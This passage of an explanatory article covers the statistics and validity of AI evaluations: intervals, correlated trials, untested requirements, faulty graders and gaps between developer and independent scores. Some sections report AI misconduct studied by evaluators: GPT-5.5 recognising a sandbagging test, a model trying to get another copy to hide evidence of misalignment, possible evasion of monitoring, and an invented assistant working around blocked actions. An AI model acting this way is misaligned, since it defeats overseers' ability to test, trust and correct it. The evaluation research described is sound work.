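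Small samples give very wide intervals, a common problem with long tasks because they are expensive to repeat. Suppose one model completes a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts and its successor does so in 6 of 10. The observed success rate has doubled, but the intervals run from 10.8% to 60.3% and from 31.3% to 83.2%. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The successor may well be better, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish that.

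A result of zero failures also needs a denominator. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a largest plausible failure rate of about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. In OpenAI's new test, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time. If that were 0 of 30 trials, the true rate could still be about 10%, while with 0 of 3,000 it would probably be below 0.1%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100 trials, an evaluator needs about 300 trials without one.

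### Why more trials don't always mean more evidence

These formulas assume that the observations are independent, and repeated trials of one item usually aren't. If an assistant goes beyond its scope once in a scenario, it will probably do so again when the scenario is repeated, because the instructions and the opportunities to overstep are the same.

Suppose the outside group in the invented example had tried each of its 60 scenarios ten times, and the assistant had passed 480 of the 600 trials, which is still 80%. Treating all 600 trials as independent gives an interval from 76.6% to 83.0%, much narrower than before. But if the assistant passed 48 scenarios every time and failed the other 12 every time, the extra 540 trials added no information about how it would handle new scenarios, and the interval should still be 68.2% to 88.2%.

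Most cases fall in between. If the correlation between trials of the same item is ρ and each item has m trials, the evaluator can divide the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With ten trials per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 trials are as informative as about 109 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 71.5% to 86.4%.

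Different items can also be related. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and Gray Swan's 25 scenarios share 11 environments. A model that knows one project well may solve many of its problems, so even the number of items can overstate the amount of evidence.

How much repeated trials help also depends on the claim. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and each requires a different calculation of uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency on each of the fixed questions, and more trials can reduce it almost to nothing. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to allow for having drawn these questions rather than similar ones.

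The model from the earlier example has a 90% chance of passing each of half the items and a 10% chance of passing each of the rest. If it is tested on 200 items with five trials each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 5.8 points for generalized accuracy. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent gives 3.1 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy.

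For generalized accuracy, an evaluator can avoid this mistake by first averaging the trials of each item, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of items. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, also recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the generalized accuracy scores were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower.

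The method gains this precision by making more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. It can also reveal questions with a suspicious level of difficulty, and it separates a model's inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. One consisted of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than when repeating a logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. This suggests that an evaluator with money for 1,000 more trials would spend it mainly on new questions for the table task, whereas repeating existing questions would help more with the logic task.

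Both parties in the invented example ran one trial per scenario, so their Wilson intervals are roughly right for generalized accuracy. The developer doesn't need an interval to say that its assistant passed 94% of these 200 scenarios. To claim that the assistant stays within scope about 94% of the time in general, it needs the interval and must also assume that its scenarios resemble a random sample of the situations its policy covers, although neither party drew its scenarios that way.

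## Which items can the test not reach?

A score covers only the items that an evaluator ran and could grade properly. When an item drops out because it crashed, the denominator reveals the loss. Other gaps don't show up in any count, because the evaluator never wrote the items or ran them under conditions that couldn't reveal the answer. A report should list these gaps beside the score. They come in five kinds:

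| Gap | How an evaluator can find it | What the report should say |
|---|---|---|
| No item tests a requirement | Match each item to a requirement and look for requirements with none | Which requirements are untested, counted as neither passed nor failed |
| The grader can't score an item correctly | Have people regrade a sample of both passes and failures | How often the grader was wrong in each direction |
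| Items are too easy or too hard | Count the items at each level of difficulty | The range with enough items, and only "at least" or "at most" beyond it |
| The test environment differs from real use | Compare its tools, permissions and session lengths with records of real use | The differences most likely to change the result |
| The model may behave differently when it recognises a test | Read its reasoning for signs that it noticed | The share of trials with such signs, and the results with and without them |

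### Requirements that no item tests

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or behaviour a test is meant to measure. It depends partly on whether the items cover every important part of that ability or behaviour. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of published benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. From 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark and divided them among 29 expert reviewers.

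Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one contested term, and an evaluator can't say which parts of it a test misses until they have decided what the parts are. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on judgement, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies never submitted to a conference, so it can't show whether those are better or worse.

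A requirement can also look covered when its items test only an easy part of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

A written policy makes gaps easier to find, because the evaluator can go through it line by line. The table below shows coverage for the invented assistant, using invented requirements.

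| Invented requirement | Developer's suite | Outside group's suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens only the files the task needs | Tested | Tested |
| 2. Writes only to approved recipients | Tested | Tested |
| 3. Leaves system settings alone | Tested | Tested |
| 4. Asks before spending money | Tested | Tested |
| 5. Asks before installing software | Tested | Tested |
| 6. Stops when told to stop | Tested | Tested |
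| 7. Uses only the accounts it was given | Tested | Not tested |
| 8. Deletes nothing without permission | Tested | Not tested |
| 9. Keeps its activity log complete | Tested | Not tested |
| 10. Doesn't work around a blocked action | Not tested | Tested |
| 11. Keeps to its scope in tasks lasting several days | Not tested | Not tested |
| 12. Keeps to its scope when working with other AI agents | Not tested | Not tested |

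The developer's results on requirements 7, 8 and 9 therefore have no independent check at all.

Developers should not count untested requirements as met. Suppose a developer calls a requirement "met" when the assistant passes at least 90% of its scenarios, and the assistant meets eight of the nine requirements it was tested on. If the developer also counted the three untested requirements as met, it could report 11 of 12, or 92%. It could then delete the scenarios for the one failed requirement and report 12 of 12. If it deleted all 200 scenarios, the result would still be 12 of 12. Reporting "eight met, one not met, three not tested" removes this incentive to test less.

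Readers can calculate how much the untested requirements could change each result. Suppose all 12 requirements come up equally often in real use, and the developer's 94% is the average across the nine it tested. The assistant would then stay within scope 0.75 × 94% = 70.5% of the time if it always broke the other three, and 95.5% if it always followed them. For the outside group, which tested seven, the range is 46.7% to 88.3%. Both ends of each range are unlikely, since an assistant that follows most of a policy probably follows some of the rest. But the long tasks and other agents that make requirements 11 and 12 hard to simulate may well make a policy harder to follow too.

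### Items that the grader can't score

A test may contain an item for a requirement and still get no usable evidence from it, because the grader marks right answers as wrong or wrong ones as right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 programming problems. OpenAI picked the problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

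- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the problem description didn't specify. One required a function with the exact name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

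OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The overall rate would be 16.4% if those were all sound, and higher if any were flawed.

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Yet the best score in the Vals AI ranking in September 2026 was 97.0%, which on the original 500 problems would mean passing at least 67 of the 82. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, but memory more likely explains many of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. While solving one, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the task didn't mention. A score above the maximum that faulty items should allow is therefore a reason to check for contamination.

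OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

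A "broken" grader can accept incorrect work as well as reject correct work. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and could pass an incomplete repair. The agents gave this as the main fault in only 4.1%. Overly strict tests make scores too low and weak ones make them too high, so readers need a count for each fault, not just "30% broken", to tell which way a score is wrong.

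A faulty grader can reverse the meaning of a result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for faults in their own software for checking safety benchmarks. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, the software had treated the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so one model's score of 99% wrongly suggested excellent fairness. On another test, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Li and colleagues also introduced a new fault while repairing an old one, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw scores.

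The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a representative sample. Suppose the invented developer has people reread a random 47 of its 188 passes and all 12 failures. They find two wrong passes, which suggests about eight among the 188, and one wrong failure. The corrected estimate is 188 − 8 + 1 = 181 of 200, or 90.5%. The developer should publish this estimate and the two error counts beside the original score of 94%.

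### Items that are too easy or too hard

A test can't measure ability beyond its hardest items, even with perfect grading. This limits METR's time horizons, because only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR therefore gives no precise estimates for models above that level.

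Five tasks are too few to precisely estimate a model's success rate on similar tasks. If a model completed three of them, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 88%. METR normally makes six attempts at each task, but the repeats add limited information because attempts at the same task often have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

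The difficulty of the long tasks is also uncertain. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. A report should therefore include the number of items that are near the top of the range and how the evaluator determined their difficulty.

A small token budget can also put an item out of reach. In simulated cyberattacks by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. When items are too easy, every strong model gets nearly full marks, so the test can't distinguish between them.

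In a test of conduct, difficulty means how strong an incentive a scenario gives the model to misbehave. If the invented assistant never goes outside its scope to use a forbidden file that would save it a minute, that is weak evidence of what it will do when the file is the only way to finish the job.

### Conditions that the test can't reproduce

Evaluators prefer tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, but most work has neither. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, because they are self-contained and don't require dealing with other people. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is graded as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Its time horizons are also based on the work of people new to a project, who need longer than experienced colleagues.

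The kind of work matters even more. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR says that horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR (2026) concludes that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. A report that gives a horizon in hours should therefore name the type of work in the same sentence.

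Testing on real conversations brings developers closer to real use than relying only on invented prompts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still hard to reconstruct the full range of contexts and environments in which people use a model. The earlier model also wrote all the previous replies, so the method can't show how the conversation would have gone if GPT-5.5 had written them.

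In the invented example, neither test environment can run for more than two hours or include a second AI agent, so requirements 11 and 12 have no scenarios. If the report gives this reason, the next evaluator also knows what to build.

### Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test

More items don't help if a model behaves well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in GPT-5.5. It gave the model reasons to think that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. A model sandbagging to avoid these outcomes would have aimed for a score below 50%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

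The model's written reasoning made this result harder to interpret. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform, compared with 0% of the samples without that incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The 52% comes from one test and is not a rate of sandbagging. Across Apollo's samples more generally, GPT-5.5 showed such signs 22.1% of the time, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex.

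GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test. The samples without signs of recognition give better evidence. If both published percentages describe the same samples, at most 0.4% of all samples had wrong answers, and 48% showed no clear sign of recognition. Even if every wrong answer fell in that 48%, the model would still have been right about 99% of the time there. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also makes this point, and notes that measuring unspoken recognition is still an open research problem.

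The same problem affects how readers should interpret improvement. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misalignment. METR thinks tests before release can't settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because settling this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A low rate of bad behaviour is still better news than a high one, other things being equal, but a report should state whether anyone compared the test rate with the model's behaviour in actual use.

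Evaluators can also decide not to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its work on 16 model releases. For Claude Opus 4.6, it says only that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment, and gives no reason. That is neither a pass nor a failure. For Meta's Muse Spark, the main finding listed is the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

### "Not eligible", "scorer not validated" and "failed"

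A requirement can lack a passing result for several reasons, and a report should keep them apart. Li and colleagues did this when they checked five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They made controlled changes to the questions and measured whether the scores changed when they should and stayed the same when they shouldn't. This gave ten combinations of model and benchmark, which they sorted as follows:

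| Status | Combinations | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 3 | The method didn't suit the benchmark | Change what the audit covers |
| Scorer not validated | 3 | Nobody had properly checked the scoring | Check the scorer |
| Failed | 2 | The result missed a numerical threshold, such as beating guesswork | Revise the evidence or the threshold |
| Exploratory | 2 | The result passed every working check, but two further checks weren't ready | Publish as provisional |
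| Confirmatory | 0 | — | — |

No combination could have reached the last status, because Li and colleagues had only proposed two of the six checks it required. They stress that the count of zero doesn't reflect the quality of the benchmarks. Their study is small, and other audits may need different categories, but merging these categories would clearly lose information. One of the failed combinations involved BBQ, a test of social bias. The model scored 34% on questions with three options, barely better than guessing. Its score didn't change when the software swapped the demographic details, which could look like perfect fairness if reported without the low score.

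A report on a model's conduct also needs to distinguish misbehavior by the model from weaknesses in the tests, because "failed" in such a report normally means that the model misbehaved. The invented requirement 11 should be labeled "not eligible", since neither suite can run for several days. If the developer had scenarios for requirement 9 but had never checked how well its grader reads activity logs, the label would be "scorer not validated". Calling both "not passed" would imply that the assistant had misbehaved, and "no violations found" would imply that it had been properly tested and had complied.

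### Can a list of gaps be complete?

Nobody can list everything a test misses. Evaluators discover some gaps only when a model does something they hadn't imagined. A short list could make readers think the test covers everything else, and a developer could hide an important gap among pages of trivial ones.

This is a good reason not to call a list complete, but it doesn't justify leaving the list out, because an evaluator can still state the gaps it knows about, how it looked for them, and when. Li and colleagues call their list of faults "non-exhaustive" and name five more that they left out because they hadn't encountered them. If the test is based on a written policy, the evaluator can list every requirement the test doesn't reach, because the policy has a fixed number of them. For other kinds of gaps, the evaluator can put those most likely to change the conclusion beside the score and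 the rest in an appendix.

For the invented developer, a short version might read: "The 94% figure covers nine of the 12 requirements. We did not test requirements 10, 11 and 12. No session lasted more than two hours, and we did not check whether the assistant recognised that it was being tested."

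## What does a gap between the two results mean?

A gap between an internal and an independent score can have at least eight causes, and several may act at once:

| Cause | How it separates two scores |
|---|---|
| Chance | The model passes an item on one attempt and fails it on the next, or a small set of items happens to be easy |
| Items | One party's items are harder, or test other parts of the claim |
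| Model version | One party tests an early checkpoint and the other tests the released model |
| Harness | One party's software gives the model better tools or a better memory |
| Budget | One party allows more reasoning, time or attempts |
| Grading | One grader accepts answers that the other rejects |
| Exclusions | One party leaves out items that the other counts as failures |
| Development | The developer improved the model with the help of one test but not the other |

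Readers can't infer the cause of a gap from its size. A developer could report a result ten points above the outside one because it exaggerated or because it honestly tested a different version of its model.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

When two parties use different items, their random errors are independent and the variances add up. For pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ items, with one trial per item, the standard error of the difference is

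SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE.

In the invented example, the developer's 94% on 200 scenarios contributes 0.94 × 0.06 / 200 = 0.00028 to the variance of the gap, and the outside group's 80% on 60 scenarios contributes 0.8 × 0.2 / 60 = 0.00267. The standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so the gap of 14.0 points has an interval from 3.4 to 24.6. About 90% of the variance comes from the outside group's small suite, so adding a thousand scenarios to the developer's suite would hardly narrow the interval.

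Chance alone is a poor explanation for a 14-point gap. But if the developer's 20 crashed scenarios count as failures, its score is 85.5%, the gap is 5.5 points, and the interval runs from −5.7 to 16.6. The two parties might then have no real disagreement. They should find out why those scenarios crashed before they argue about whose scenarios were fairer. Neither interval accounts for the developer having reported the best of 12 runs. That selection alone could have added about 3.5 points to its score if the checkpoints were equally good and their scores independent.

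When both parties run the same items, a hard item tends to lower both scores, so the error from choosing the items cancels out of the difference. The evaluator subtracts one party's result from the other's on every item and calculates

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. With one trial per item, this takes only two counts. If b items passed only in the developer's run and c passed only in the outside run, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

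Suppose the outside group reruns the developer's 200 scenarios and the assistant passes 180, against 188 in the developer's run. The assistant passed ten scenarios only in the developer's run and two only in the outside group's. Comparing the results scenario by scenario gives a gap of 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.3. The formula for runs on different scenarios, which uses only the two totals, would give an interval from −1.3 to 9.3, and the parties would wrongly conclude that chance could easily explain the gap. To make the scenario-by-scenario comparison, they have to exchange their results for each scenario, which readers can rarely reconstruct from published reports.

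### Do developers overstate their scores?

The clearest comparison comes from Epoch AI, which took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own scores with the developers' on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It divided each gap by the standard error of Epoch's score and called the gap significant if the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) was below 0.05.

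| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
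| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the eight gaps is significant. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so the figure for its model is a third party's result that the company endorsed.

This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but the test can't detect small exaggerations. With standard errors between 2 and 3.2 points, a gap must exceed about 4 to 6 points to be significant.

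The test is also less sensitive than it could be, because most of Epoch's standard error comes from the choice of questions, and both parties used the same ones. In a separate article on benchmarking, Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. For a model that scores 84.5%, the average of eight runs would have a standard error of at most 0.9 points from variation in the model's answers, compared with the 2.2 points in the table for GPT-5. If both parties ran the benchmark that often and compared results question by question, they could probably detect a gap of two or three points.

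Developers' scores also tend to be higher than Epoch's. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher, and the average gap over all seven is 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 198. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would fall above it about 6% of the time. Treating the seven gaps as a random sample gives an interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average, so a small upward bias is quite likely. Developers could be exaggerating, but the bias could also come from Epoch's set-up, which it used to test every model. If that set-up gets slightly less out of a model than the developer's does, nearly all the developers' scores would be higher. Epoch acknowledges that its analysis would miss such a bias.

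A broader study, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a larger average gap. Sam Donahue's project at SPAR, an AI safety fellowship, compared 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (interval 3.51 to 6.55), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

Donahue took the scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself; LLM Stats, which gathers developers' own figures; and Epoch AI, which has both kinds. A model's name often differs from one collection to another, so the project used a language model to match the names. It then checked whether the two scores in each pair came from the same model, benchmark version and method, again using a language model where the records were incomplete.

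SPAR's *How We Built This* lists the weaknesses of this procedure. An audit of the project found 27 problems, including a method of choosing model variants that favours reasoning models, rough rules for putting scores on one scale, and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. Gemini 3 Flash did all the verification, so one systematic error could affect many pairs. The sample also contains only models that both a developer and an outsider had scored, so it leaves out the scores that *Evaluation Cards* would label as reported only by the developer.

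The project's own pages don't agree either. One gives a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison of American and Chinese developers, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. More importantly, the methodology page presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, although the average gap is 25 times as large. Both figures could be right if most gaps are tiny and a few are very large. For example, if three quarters of the pairs differed by 0.2 points and the rest by 19.4, the average would be 5.0. The project does describe the gaps as skewed towards high values.

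If that is what happened, "over-reporting", the project's name for the gap, is probably the wrong word for much of it. A developer trying to flatter its model would hardly need to add 19 points, so a gap that large more likely comes from a different harness or a mismatched model version. The median gap and the harness behind each score would be better evidence of developers' honesty than the average gap.

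### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

OpenAI's o3 model is a well-known case of a large gap. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had funded. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, on 18 April 2025.

According to Techstrong AI, Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing during the test, or run a different set of problems, since an early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the version Epoch used had 290.

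Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, because the interval for the difference would run from 7.8 to 22.2 points even if the two sets had no problems in common. If the 290 problems include the original 180, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap either. Epoch's 10% means about 29 solved problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released model would have solved only 16% of that set, about nine points below OpenAI's figure.

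The amount of computing used was probably a major reason for the gap. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower-bound score, which matched the 10% that Epoch reported in April.

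The o3 model also changed between its preview and its release. The non-profit ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% and the released o3 scored 41%, each at its own low computing setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that customers couldn't get the computing power the preview had used. The preview had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had not trained on it directly. Because ARC Prize ran both tests, a stricter outside evaluator can't explain the 35-point gap.

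No published FrontierMath result separates the effect of the model from that of the computing power. To separate them, OpenAI would have to run the December model at April's settings on April's problems. Both scores may be accurate, but the 25% was evidence of what OpenAI could achieve at great expense, while the 10% was a better guide for somebody deciding whether to use the product.

The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by someone who had tried such problems on the model, suggests that OpenAI gave o3-mini more time to reason, more tools and, in some experiments, several attempts.

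### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two scores from one evaluator

A gap can also appear when one party runs both tests. ARC Prize produced both the 62.7% and the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test of interactive puzzles. (A score on this test depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of puzzles solved.)

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort:

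| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The well-known pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, mixes two effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. The Next Web reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, while the published announcement gave a figure above 99%. The table suggests that OpenAI may have replaced the result for the highest effort with the best of the six results. The 1.3-point difference between the two effort levels could easily be noise.

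OpenAI had already traced a low score on this test to the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, describes what the company found when it read the attempts of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed that these settings matter a great deal.

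ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with the features OpenAI sells. It is misleading to compare one model's score from the first setup with another model's score from the second. Many reports did this by setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the standard harness, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did too. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

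Other companies' models also score higher with better harnesses. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web.

### How much the rest of the set-up matters

The harness usually matters less than it did for Astra. Changing the harness still moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and Epoch AI found that it had a larger effect there than any other part of the set-up.

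The interface used to reach the model can matter as much. Most AI companies let outsiders reach their models through an interface in OpenAI's older format, so one program can test them all. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a score 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, when it used its own interface instead. OpenAI reported a difference of up to three points on SWE-bench Verified between its newer and older interfaces.

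Anyone can host an open model, so an outside evaluator has to choose a hosting company. Epoch found that Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort. Hosts had more trouble with a newly released model than with an established one. An independent score from launch week may therefore be too low because of hosting problems that are gone a month later.

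By comparison, the wording of the prompt made little difference on GPQA Diamond. Popular testing programs word the question differently and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, anywhere from 0 to 1. Epoch saw a six-point spread across such settings, which was not statistically significant on so small a test. Scores varied about as much when it repeated the test with the same settings.

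Excluding tasks from the score can produce a gap even when the model and the harness are the same. When ARC Prize tested o3 at high reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-1, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing 63 counted as failures, the score would be about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the model had returned too few answers. It also found that the model was more accurate on the tasks it finished first, so the 82% probably overstated its ability.

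With enough care, an outsider can eliminate most of these differences. Borislav Mavrin retested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b under roughly the company's conditions. Nexairi reports that in his tests the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%. On a mathematics test with tools, it scored 91.7%, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%.

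### In what order should the parties look for the cause?

The parties can save themselves expensive tests by starting with checks that need only the published numbers:

1. Calculate both scores with the same rule for crashes, refusals and cheating.
2. Calculate the interval for the difference. If it includes zero, the parties need more items before they can be confident that there is a gap to explain.
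3. Compare the model version, reasoning effort and token budget. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its limit of one million tokens for each FrontierMath problem. If the settings differ, one party should rerun its test with the other's.
4. Exchange the saved outputs and apply both graders to all of them. The outputs stay the same, so any change in a score must come from the grading.
5. Compare the scores on shared items or, if there are none, on shared requirements.
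6. Run each suite in the other party's harness. If the developer's suite still gives about 94% in the outside group's harness, the harness probably isn't the cause.
7. Test an early checkpoint and the final one on both suites. If the model improved by ten points on the developer's suite and by one on the outside group's, the developer has probably fitted the model to its own scenarios.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used the fourth check in an audit of eight computer-security benchmarks and ten models. It kept the models' outputs and changed only how software extracted the answers from them. One model's score changed by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. So grading differences seldom explain a large gap, but regrading saved outputs is easy enough to be worth doing before rerunning a model.

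Suppose the two parties in the invented example make the fifth check. On the six requirements that both suites test, the assistant passed 120 of the developer's 132 scenarios (90.9%) and 45 of the outside group's 52 (86.5%). The gap is only 4.4 points, with an interval from −6.1 to 14.9. Most of the original 14 points would come from the requirements that only one party tested. The assistant passed all 68 of the developer's other scenarios but only three of the outside group's other eight, in which the group blocked an action to see whether the assistant would work around it.

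The parties can't just add up the effects of separate checks. Counting the crashes as failures reduces the original gap by 8.5 points, and looking only at shared requirements reduces it by 9.6. Those reductions add up to 18.1 points, but the original gap is only 14. If all 20 crashes happened in the shared requirements and counted as failures, the developer's score there would be 120 of 152, or 78.9%, which is lower than the outside group's score.

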